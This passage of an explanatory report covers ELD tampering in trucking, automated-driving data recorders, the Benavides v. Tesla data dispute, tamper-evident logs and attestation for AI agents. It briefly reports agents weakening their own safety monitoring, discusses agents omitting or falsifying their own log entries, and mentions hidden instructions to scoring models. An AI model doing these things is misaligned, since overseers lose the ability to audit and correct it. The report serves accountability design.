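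The bigger weakness of removals is that a supplier can return under another name. Researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade body that studies truck cybersecurity, say that dozens of listed ELDs may run on the same software platforms (reported in Wilkens, 2026, *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*). If ten brands share one program and FMCSA removes one, the other nine can still have the same flaw. A customer who wants to keep cheating can switch to one of them, perhaps without learning a new app.

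Phoenix ELD may be an example. The lawyers for EMI's former drivers linked it to nine other ELDs with the same business address in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the same organiser. By March 2026, FMCSA had removed some of them from the list but not others. The devices it removed in May included Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which shared an address and ownership with Phoenix.

A list of brands is therefore a poor guide to which devices have a flaw. The EU's list of vulnerable tachographs names exact software versions instead.

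### Do companies that tamper have more crashes?

A CVSA study published in December 2026 found that companies caught tampering with ELDs also crash more often (Lockridge, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, 2026). CVSA combined two years of each company's crash records and inspection results with US inspection data from International Roadcheck, a three-day campaign held May 12 to 14 that focused on ELD tampering that year. Inspectors carried out 54,575 inspections across North America during the campaign, but the study used only those in the United States (FleetOwner, *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*, 2026, for the inspection count).

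Companies cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than companies where inspectors had found no tampering. Inspectors also ordered the cited companies' drivers and vehicles off the road more often.

CVSA warns that these are associations. Tired drivers crash more, so falsified hours could well explain part of the difference. But a company that cheats on hours may also neglect its brakes or hire inexperienced drivers. The higher rate of unsafe vehicles supports this second explanation, because falsifying a log does not by itself cause mechanical defects.

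Some companies in the comparison group were probably tampering without getting caught. If they crashed as often as the cited companies, the true difference would be larger than 55.7%. But if inspectors look harder at companies with bad records, they will find more tampering there, which would make the difference look larger than it is.

Before CVSA published the study, ATA had already put the figure in its November plan for reforming ELDs (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026). The figure is a good reason to inspect tampering companies more closely, but it doesn't show how many crashes lawmakers would prevent by making ELDs impossible to alter.

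### Stricter vetting

FMCSA announced a new vetting process at the start of December 2025, meant to block non-compliant devices before they reached the list, as CCJ's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025) reported. If an application falls short, the supplier must provide more information or go through a further review. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) presents the change as a response to "bad actors" who used fraudulent ELDs to break the limits on driving hours.

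Better vetting should keep out the most careless applicants, and it puts little burden on honest companies. *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating*, an article on the Canadian site trucknews.com, says the agency had not yet said whether the vetting would also cover devices already on its list. OOIDA welcomed the plan but wanted to see the technical details. FMCSA removed its record number of devices almost a year later, which suggests that much of the problem came from devices it had accepted under the old process.

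Vetting also happens mostly at registration. The application wouldn't reveal a supplier that submitted accurate documents and a working device, then sold edited logs to its customers a month later.

### Independent certification

ATA and CVSA have jointly asked for outside experts to test ELDs, as Canada already requires, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. Leaders of the state trucking associations went further in CCJ's *Trucking association leaders offer recommendations on getting bad actors out of industry*, asking FMCSA to end self-certification, require independent tests and demand evidence that a device resists tampering before listing it.

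Barrs has promised to end self-certification too. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a fuller plan, which ATA published in November 2026, that combines independent certification with better fraud detection and closer oversight of suppliers. Fraud detection and oversight matter at least as much as certification, because a laboratory tests a device, while the alleged fraud at EMI was a service that people provided through a chat. To have much chance of finding it, someone would have to return unannounced after the test and examine the supplier's systems.

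Independent tests have other drawbacks. Suppliers would pass the cost on to trucking companies, and the cost per truck would be highest for small suppliers with few customers to share it. FMCSA had already estimated in 2015 that new ELDs would cost the industry over $1 billion a year. If suppliers could choose their laboratory, the laboratory would have a reason to be lenient, as tachograph workshops do with the hauliers who pay them. Approved devices can still have flaws, and two tachograph models needed compulsory security updates in 2026.

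Independent certification would still be a clear improvement. At present, an inspector who suspects a listed ELD cannot assume that anyone but its supplier has tested it. If each certificate covered one exact version of the software, the inspector could compare the device with the certified version. Certification would also make it harder to sell the same flawed program under ten names, if the laboratories shared their results.

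### Changing the rule

Self-certification is part of the 2015 rule, so FMCSA would have to amend the rule to abolish it. In 2022, the agency asked for public comments on certification and the removal process in *Electronic Logging Device Revisions*, an early notice that comes before a formal proposal. FMCSA finalized a change to the ELD regulations in June 2026, but it only ended the requirement to keep the device's manual in the truck.

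Rules like this take years. FMCSA issued its first modern standard for electronic recorders in April 2010, a court struck it down in 2011, and FMCSA proposed a replacement in 2014 and made ELDs compulsory at the end of 2017. Opponents could sue over a new rule too, and FMCSA would have to decide what to do about the ELDs already in trucks. In 2014, ATA and other industry groups wanted companies to be allowed to keep their older recorders for the life of the vehicle. Letting companies keep their current ELDs in the same way would spare honest ones the cost of new equipment, but it would also let dishonest ones keep the devices the new rule was meant to eliminate.

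## How do cars record whether a person or the software was driving?

United Nations rules require cars that can drive themselves on motorways to record every switch of control between the driver and the software, including when and why it happened. This is the closest that existing law comes to requiring a record of autonomy mode. China has a similar rule. The US regulator instead makes companies report crashes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a death in Florida, the plaintiffs had to recover car data that Tesla had said it did not have.

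### What the UN recorder stores

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can let the system drive but has to take over when it signals. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean stopping. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

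Each of these cars needs a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The EU AI Act lets the provider work out which events to log, but Regulation 157 lists them. The DSSAD must make an entry when:

- the driver activates the system
- the system turns off, because the driver used the off switch or overrode it by steering, accelerating or braking
- the system signals the driver to take over
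- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- a minimum risk manoeuvre starts
- the car detects a collision, or a severe failure occurs

The regulation lists eight possible reasons for a request to take over. They include a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, a system failure, and a driver who has unbuckled or left the seat.

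Each entry in the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) gives the event, such as a mode change, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software that was present when the event occurred. The DSSAD doesn't have to record continuously who is driving, because an investigator can look up the last mode change.

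Suppose a driver turns the system on at 17:40:00. At 17:58:12 it signals the driver to take over because of unexpected roadworks. At 17:58:19 the driver turns the wheel, which switches the system off, and at 17:58:21 the car hits a barrier. A recorder that stored only the mode at impact would show that a person was driving. The DSSAD entries show that the software had driven for 18 minutes, and that the driver took seven seconds to respond and then had about two seconds to avoid the barrier. The entries use whole seconds, so that last interval could be anything from just over one second to just under three.

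The reason for the request matters as much as the time. A court would examine the manufacturer's role more closely if the entry gave "system failure" instead of an unplanned event, and the driver's conduct more closely if it gave "driver not present or unbuckled".

### How it differs from a crash recorder

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves details such as speed, braking and steering around a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the requirements for these recorders. The recorder saves an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar device fires. It needs room for only three events, and the regulation leaves out the date, time, location and driver.

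A crash recorder provides good evidence of how hard a car braked. But if a driver takes the wheel from the software and narrowly misses a cyclist, the recorder probably saves nothing because there was no impact. The DSSAD would record the takeover.

Regulation 157 requires that, after a crash, investigators can retrieve the crash data together with the DSSAD entries from at least the last 30 seconds before the crash recorder's trigger. If there were no entries in those 30 seconds, they must still be able to retrieve the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on. Without this rule, investigators would find no entries for a car that had driven itself steadily for an hour before a crash, and could mistake that for manual driving.

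National law can require removing the date and time from these combined data to protect privacy. Each entry then shows only how long before the trigger it occurred. A crash investigator can still see the sequence of events, but the data are harder to match with a phone record or traffic camera footage.

### Storage, software and tampering

Regulation 157 sets no minimum number of entries that the record must hold. The manufacturer must document the capacity, and new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, based on a study of six months' use, or about 14 a day. That should be ample after a serious crash, when the car usually stops being driven, but if a dispute begins a year later about a car still in daily use, the relevant entries may have been overwritten.

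The manufacturer defines the software identification number, which covers the software relevant to type approval. It is closer to an approval number than to a hash of the software. The number may also be stored outside the car, in which case the manufacturer declares the software versions to the approval authority.

The regulation requires only that stored data have "adequate protection against manipulation", such as erasure. It does not require signatures or a copy outside the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer must demonstrate the protection during type approval, which is better than the self-certification used for US electronic logs. However, the tachograph rules are much more specific.

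Anyone with legal access can read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, even if the main power supply has failed. The manufacturer must publish or supply instructions for doing so.

A broader UN regulation will extend recording to cars that need no driver. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving that require a data storage system, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to a July 30 treaty notice from the United Nations (2026).

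UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to store the data on or off the vehicle, as long as others can retrieve them through a publicly available standard. If the car has controls for a human driver, its display must also show when the system was activated and deactivated. An owner can use the display to check a manufacturer's account, but if the data are stored off the vehicle, the manufacturer could hold the only full copy.

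Custody of the record is especially important when no person was driving. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering association, notes that the automated system then "could be the only witness of a collision event".

### China's recorder

China's mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2026 for new models seeking type approval. It draws on Regulation 157 but puts more emphasis on liability. It aims to help determine liability and the causes of crashes, according to *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data* from SESEC, a European standards office in China. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the DSSAD was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the software was in control,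 and that liability was a secondary use.

The standard defines two types of recorder. Type I saves detailed data around a collision or when the automated system requests braking harder than 5 m/s². Type II records continuously while the automated system is on. Passenger cars and light vans may use either, but buses and heavier trucks must have Type II.

An earlier consultation draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gives more detail, though the final figures may differ. It requires a Type I recorder to save up to 15 seconds of data before a collision and five seconds after it. The data include outside images or video, the positions of up to nine nearby objects, and whether the driver was in the seat, buckled in and able to take over. A Type II recorder must hold at least eight hours of such data.

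| | Crash recorder (UN 160) | DSSAD (UN 157) | Type I recorder (Chinese draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | Impact or airbag | Mode change, emergency, collision or failure | Mode change, collision, hard braking or failure |
| Date and time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for a mode change | No | Yes | No separate field |
| Location | No | Not required | Yes, to about 11 metres |
| Minimum capacity | 3 events | Set by manufacturer | 2,500 timestamps and 5 detailed events |

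Records made under the Chinese draft would probably give a better picture of a crash, because they include what the car's sensors detected, but records made under the UN regulation make it easier to tell why an ordinary change of mode happened. The draft's code for "automated driving ended" doesn't include the cause. A separate code shows that the driver used the on/off control, but otherwise an investigator has to infer the cause from steering and pedal data, which a Type I recorder saves only around a collision or hard braking.

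The draft is also stricter about tampering. The recorder must protect data from alteration, malicious deletion and forgery, and if someone defeats this protection, the failure must be detectable and logged. Manufacturers must either give third parties a way to extract the data independently or use a uniform method. But if a Type I recorder is full of locked crash events, the draft allows the car's copy to be erased once the manufacturer has stored all of them safely on its own servers, which leaves the manufacturer with sole custody of the evidence.

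Chinese courts may order a manufacturer or operator to provide "true and complete" event data, including data from driver assistance, when it is needed to establish the cause of a crash, under guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes this guidance and notes that it complements the recorder standard, but the author compiled the guide with language models and calls it non-authoritative.

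### Why the US counts the last 30 seconds

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required crash reports under a standing order covering two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving while it is on. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise throughout.

A notice in the Federal Register (2021) explains that named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes on public roads once they learn of them. A crash counts if either kind of system was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA shortened the reports in a later amendment but kept the 30-second rule.

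If the order counted only systems that were on at impact, it would miss crashes in which the software or the driver ended automation just before impact. In 2022, NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, had on average stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Accurately recording Autopilot as "off at impact" would have been almost useless for deciding whether a person or the software had been driving.

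At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds. The rule therefore also covers crashes in which the driver took over in plenty of time and then made their own mistake. This is reasonable for a reporting requirement meant to bring crashes to the regulator's attention. To assign blame, investigators need to know when and why the system turned off.

Reports under the order depend on what companies know and how they describe it. A company that receives data automatically from its cars will probably hear about more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. NHTSA also says that companies have reported Level 2 assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. These errors misstate whether the driver or the software was supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA says it is working with the companies to correct them.

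NHTSA has also changed its charts to count automated-driving crashes by the type of system engaged before the crash, instead of by what the car was equipped with. The earlier method identified what the car could do instead of what it was doing, and an AI product name has the same weakness.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-car site Electrek.

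Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla and sought the data the car had collected just before the crash, including what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it didn't have the data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from a chip taken from the car, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla later acknowledged that its servers had held a copy. Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety.

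Tesla also argued that McGee was solely to blame for the crash, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, while he looked for the phone. It added that no car in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to operate on roads it was not designed for.

Both sides could accept that Autopilot was on and still disagree about who was driving, because a driver can control the speed with the accelerator while the software steers. Recording only "Autopilot: on" or only "driver override" would omit what one of them was doing. Regulation 157 handles this better because it treats an override by the accelerator as a separate reason, but it does not cover driver assistance like the 2019 Autopilot.

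In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court used Tesla's share of the compensation, that would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law.

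Even if Tesla's mistake was innocent, the plaintiffs needed access to the car's computer to prove that the data existed. If a scrapyard had crushed the car, they would have had to rely on a search by the company they were suing. A manufacturer may have good reason to keep crash data on its servers, where a fire or collision cannot destroy them. But once the manufacturer is a party to the case, the other side has reason to doubt the data it produces and any claim that it cannot find the rest.

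### An agent has more than two modes

Car recorders are a useful precedent for AI agents because they record each change of control with its time, cause and software version. The comparison is weaker for defining the mode, which is easier for a car because a lane-keeping system is normally on or off and there is only one steering wheel.

The wholesaler's agent from the first section might be free to read emails, need approval for payments above £10,000, and be forbidden to change a supplier's bank details. If an agent has ten tools, and each can be free to use, subject to approval or forbidden, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations, before counting spending limits. A court could not tell from an entry of "autonomous mode: on" whether a person had to approve the £40,000 payment. It would need a record of the permission that applied to that tool and amount at 14:02.

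A driver who takes over also leaves physical evidence, such as force on the steering wheel or pressure on a pedal, whereas a person supervising an AI agent may leave only a click. If an employee clicked "approve all" in the morning, the log might correctly list a payment made that afternoon as approved, even though nobody had looked at it.

A fixed 30-second window would not suit agents either. Crashes develop within seconds, but an agent may use a permission that someone granted weeks earlier. The UN's fallback rule is a closer fit. It looks back to the last change of mode, however long ago, but no further than the last time someone switched the car on. An agent that runs for months has no such obvious starting point.

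The wholesaler would also be worse off than the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who had a car with a second copy of the data inside it. If the agent ran entirely on the provider's servers, the wholesaler would have no such hardware to examine.

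## Can a log be built so that later changes show?

A log can reveal later changes if someone outside the company holds a short fingerprint of it. Browsers already rely on such logs to check the certificates that secure websites, and several proposals from 2026 apply the same techniques to AI. These techniques expose changes to entries the company has already published, but they cannot show that an entry was true or that the company logged everything its AI did.

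### Chaining entries together

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The wholesaler can therefore send its insurer only the latest hash, and comparing the log against it will reveal any later change to the entries it covers. Without the chain, the wholesaler would have to send a hash for every line, and a busy agent writes thousands of lines a day.

Suppose the agent makes eight entries on the Tuesday of the fraud, and the third is the £40,000 payment. If someone later alters entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy inside entry 4. Updating that copy changes entry 4's hash, so the copy inside entry 5 no longer matches, and so on to the last entry. A forger with access to the log can recompute the whole chain in a fraction of a second, but the last hash will differ from the original. If the wholesaler sent the original last hash to its insurer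 on Tuesday evening, the insurer can detect a change to any of the eight entries.

A chain makes it awkward to prove that a single entry belongs to the log. To connect entry 3 to the insurer's hash, the wholesaler has to hand over entries 4 to 8 as well. A provider that logs a million actions a day might have to disclose hundreds of thousands of other customers' entries to prove that one entry belongs.

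### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, describes the method in the draft standard *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025). Each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values below it:

```
                   root
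            /               \
        H1234               H5678
       /     \             /     \
     H12     H34         H56     H78
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and the root depends on all eight entries. The wholesaler sends only the root to its insurer.

To prove later that the payment was in the log, the wholesaler gives the court entry 3 and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The court then does four calculations:

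1. It hashes entry 3 to get H3.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It combines H1234 with H5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the insurer's copy, entry 3 was in the log when the insurer received the root. To get a false entry accepted, the wholesaler would have to find a second text that leads to the same root, and nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. The court never sees the other seven entries. It needs one hash for each level above the bottom row, which means three hashes for a tree with eight entries. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash, so checking an entry in a log of about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

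The same tree can show that a log has only grown. Suppose the insurer received a root at noon, when the log had six entries, and another in the evening, when it had eight. The noon root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The wholesaler supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The insurer recomputes the noon root from the first two hashes and the evening root from all three. If both match the roots it received, nobody changed or removed any of the first six entries between noon and evening. The IETF calls this a consistency proof, and it calls the proof for a single entry an inclusion proof.

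### Adding a time from outside

The insurer's copy shows roughly when the log existed, but a court may want a more formal source. A time-stamping authority is an independent service that receives only a hash of the entry, adds the current time and signs the two together.

A stamp from 14:03 proves that the entry existed by then, so the wholesaler cannot have written it that evening after discovering the fraud. The entry could still be older than the stamp, or false. The wholesaler could also get two contradictory entries stamped at 14:03, one with "approval required" and one with "approval not required", and later produce whichever helped its case. A shared log makes this much riskier, because others could find both versions.

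### How browsers use transparency logs

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates from many issuing companies, so one careless or hacked company can give an impostor a valid certificate for someone else's site. To expose such certificates, Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can check them for certificates in its name that it never requested.

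When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed time stamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the time stamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log's operator cannot supply one, the time stamp is evidence that the operator broke that promise.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks, but the roots would differ. An earlier IETF draft explains that people can catch this by comparing roots and consistency proofs. A log with a single reader offers little protection against this fraud, because that reader has nobody to compare with.

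Certificate logs are also fairly complete because Chrome and Safari reject public certificates without a log's time stamp, so an impostor gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Hashes play no part in this. AI agents currently face no such requirement. The wholesaler's bank made the £40,000 payment without checking whether anyone had logged it.

### Three proposals for AI

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt for each response from a model. Sokolov proposes an "action evidence package" for each action an agent takes. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a record for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. None of the three records both the settings and the autonomy mode in full:

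| | Tsyrulnikov's receipt | Sokolov's package | Bicakci's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the model's files | Only through added hardware evidence | Measurement that includes the weights |
| Settings | No separate fields | Tool calls made, but no other settings | Prompt template, scoring rules and security-critical configuration |
| Autonomy mode | No | Partly: who or what authorised the action | No |
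| Input and output | Hashes of both | Inputs and outcome | Hashes of both, and the full output |

### Receipts for single responses

Tsyrulnikov's receipt comes from software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including from its operator. After each response, the software fills in 16 required fields and signs them:

- the issuer, the time, a unique number for the receipt and the receipt's format
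- the model's name, its version label and the hash of its files
- the hashes of the request and the response
- the hash of the hardware's attestation document, and measurements of the loaded software
- the version of the operator's policy, a sequence number, the running time, the peak memory use and a "security mode"

A typical receipt takes up less than a kilobyte, so a provider could store a million of them in under a gigabyte.

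Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the signature proves little, and sorts the 16 fields by how an outsider could check them. The wholesaler could check three with its own copies of the request and response and a trusted hash of the model. Two more become credible once someone has verified the hardware's evidence. For the other 11, an outsider can only trust the software that signed them. These include the time, which on Amazon's Nitro system comes from the host machine's clock.

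The receipt has no fields for sampling settings, such as the degree of randomness in the model's answers. It covers the system prompt only if the software treats the prompt as part of the request, and then only as part of a single hash. Tsyrulnikov lists sampling settings, a separate hash of the system prompt and a log of tool calls as candidates for a future version. A customer could then reject a receipt that listed the wrong settings, but generally couldn't confirm that the listed settings were used by rerunning the model, because AI chips don't give exactly the same results each time.

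The "security mode" has only two values, "production" and "evaluation". It lets honest software mark its receipts as coming from a test, so that nobody relies on them by mistake. Tsyrulnikov forbids treating "production" as evidence that a system is secure, since dishonest software could write it too. The mode also doesn't record autonomy, so a receipt for the wholesaler's payment order would look the same whether or not a person had to approve the payment.

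The model's hash identifies the files on disk, but software can round the weights after loading them. The receipt would then contain the same hash even though a slightly different model answered. The hashes of the request and response also don't prove that the model produced that response to that request, so a court would still need evidence about the software that connected them.

Hashes can also leak short messages. If a response can only be "approve" or "refuse", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know the value can check the hash.

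The receipt is a long way from being a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and Tsyrulnikov's is listed there as "Work in Progress". The second revision is dated July 5, 2026 and expires on January 6, 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The attestation working group's IETF page, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, lists it among related drafts, not among the group's own documents. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written software that issues and checks the receipts, which it describes as a demonstration. According to a disclosure filed with the IETF, a pending patent application may cover parts of the draft, with a royalty-free licence offered to everyone.

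It also competes with other drafts. The IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) proposes a smaller receipt that ties a decision to the hash of a request. Two more drafts on proving which model answered a request appeared in the last week of November 2026. A company issuing receipts today would have to guess which format courts and auditors will accept.

### Evidence packages for agents

Sokolov's package comes closest to recording autonomy. Each entry contains the action's identifier, the authority behind the action, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The authority can be a person who approved the action, a credential that someone delegated to the agent, or an automated policy check. The agent's software signs the entries and chains them together.

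For the £40,000 payment, this would answer the court's main question, because the entry would identify the employee who approved it or the standing rule that allowed it. The entry would not show what else the agent was allowed to do at 14:02, which matters if the fraudster had first got the agent to change the supplier's bank details.

Sokolov wants to tie each package to a statement from the hardware, so that a reviewer can check separately whether the action was authorised and whether the machine matched the company's description. An authorised action on a mismatched machine would be the most revealing combination, because the company's own log would look normal.

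Sokolov tested the second verdict with software that imitates a security chip. A fresh, correct statement passed. After Sokolov changed the value that stood for the model, the check reported a mismatch. It also rejected an old statement for being out of date and a forged outcome for not matching the signed statement. The test used an invented action and no real model, so it shows that the steps work together but gives little evidence of how they would withstand an attack on real hardware.

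### Scoring grant applications

A funding agency that uses AI to score applications has good reason to keep its scoring rules secret, since applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and rules it had approved. Bicakci's design tries to provide that proof while keeping the rules secret.

The agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt template in a transparency log, so it cannot later claim to have approved a different configuration. When an application arrives, the agency hashes the original file, strips out hidden text and hashes the cleaned version. It also records anything suspicious it finds, because applicants sometimes hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata.

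The model then scores the cleaned application inside a TEE. The record contains the hashes of the original file, the cleaned version, the model's full input and its output. It also contains the output itself, the measurement of what the machine loaded, the hardware's attestation report and a time stamp from an outside authority. The TEE signs the record, and the agency adds it to a log like those for web certificates.

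If the agency had quietly removed a page before scoring, an auditor could find out by repeating the cleaning on the original file. The applicant also has a copy of that file and can check its hash. This is an advantage over the wholesaler's position, because part of the evidence came from outside the agency.

Bicakci's record includes more settings than the other two, although it does not list sampling settings by name. It has no autonomy field because the design allows only one mode, in which the AI advises and a human panel decides. The panel's decision goes into a separate record. Leaving out the autonomy field works for grants, but a record for an agent whose permissions change during a task would need a field for them.

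Bicakci adds that none of this shows the scores were fair. The agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved configurations, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator or another independent body to keep it.

### What the log cannot show

Hashes protect an entry only from the moment an outsider receives a root that covers it. If a provider publishes a root every hour, it can rewrite the entry for the 14:02 payment undetected until 15:00. After that, any change or deletion will show.

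False entries get the same protection as true ones, so if a supplier of electronic logging devices rewrote a driver's hours before publishing the root hash, the log would still pass every check.

Missing entries are harder to detect. Tsyrulnikov points out that a transparency log cannot detect a receipt that its issuer never submitted. If receipts are numbered, a wholesaler who receives 1, 2 and 4 can tell that receipt 3 is missing, but not that the provider left out the last receipt or never gave an action a number. The numbers in Tsyrulnikov's receipts also start again whenever the software restarts, and compromised software can assign any number.

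Tsyrulnikov suggests adding rules to the log, such as compulsory submission, a list of all the receipts in each session, or clients that require an inclusion proof. Browsers do something similar to the last of these. If the wholesaler's bank refused any payment order without proof of a log entry, the agent could not make an unlogged payment through that bank. The bank would have to agree to this, and every other service the agent used would need a similar rule.

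A signature proves only which key was used, so a thief with a copy of the provider's key can sign receipts that look genuine. The key inside a receipt also does not establish who issued it, according to the IETF draft on AI Attestation Receipts, so the wholesaler would have to get the provider's public key from a source it trusted.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log or use the signing key could leave out an action or sign a false account before anyone outside receives a root hash, and checking the hashes would not reveal it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

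The logging software has to run where the agent has no permission to change it, with a key the agent cannot use. It should also record the agent's requests and tool calls directly, because a log that relies on the agent's own reports can be false from the start. This separation protects the log from the agent, but the provider still controls the logging software.

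## What can hardware attestation prove about the model that ran?

Hardware attestation can prove that a genuine chip loaded an exact set of software, because the chip signs a record of what it loaded with a key the machine's operator cannot reach. With extra steps, it can also prove which weights the software used and which answer they gave. Transparency logs leave the provider in control of the software that writes the log, and attestation helps with that problem. The published designs are much weaker at proving the model's settings and autonomy. Most existing products serve customers who want to check a machine before sending it data, and a court asking about a payment made months ago would need more evidence than that check provides.

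### From the factory to a signed report

Suppose the wholesaler's provider runs the agent on a server that supports attestation. The chip's maker puts a secret key into each processor at the factory, and software on the server cannot read it. The maker also publishes a root certificate, which lets anyone check whether a signature came from one of its chips.

When the server starts, it measures its software, which means hashing each component before running it. A security chip adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

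new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)

Sokolov explains that the register's final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If the provider replaces the operating system, the final value will be different.

The model then runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Recent TEEs hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, so they can run ordinary software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that are unavailable to the rest of the server. Without this isolation, an operator could start the approved software and then alter it in memory.

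To get evidence, an outsider sends the server a nonce, a random number used once. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a small field that software inside the TEE can fill in. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

A verifier then checks the signature and nonce and compares the measurements with the expected values. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes the result as a certificate "showing that something came from software with a certain hash".

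A hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software with that hash does. An uninspected program could record one model's name and run another model. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an AI company's encrypted service, describes making the code open source and reproducible so that an outsider can rebuild the software and confirm that it gives the expected measurements. The verifier also checks that debugging is off, since a debugger could let the operator look inside the TEE.

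### Adding the graphics chip

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which a report from the main processor does not automatically cover. A GPU can produce its own signed report, but Intel's documentation warns that GPU-only attestation is incomplete. The GPU's report leaves out the software on the main processor, which decides what to send to the GPU. Separate reports from the processor and the GPU are not enough either, because they could come from different servers. As Asokan points out, the verifier has to establish both that the GPU is trustworthy and that the processor used that GPU.

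Designers have linked the processor's attestation report to the GPU's in several ways. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, put the hash of the GPU's report into the free field of the processor's report, so nobody can substitute another GPU's report later. The two chips also set up shared encryption keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GPU releases those keys only after the attestation checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

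Intel also runs a verification service. It checks the processor's evidence itself, sends the GPU's evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA, and issues one signed token. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at the two companies, say this token contains a separate token for each chip. The largest models need several GPUs at once. One request can cover eight GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts the links between them too.

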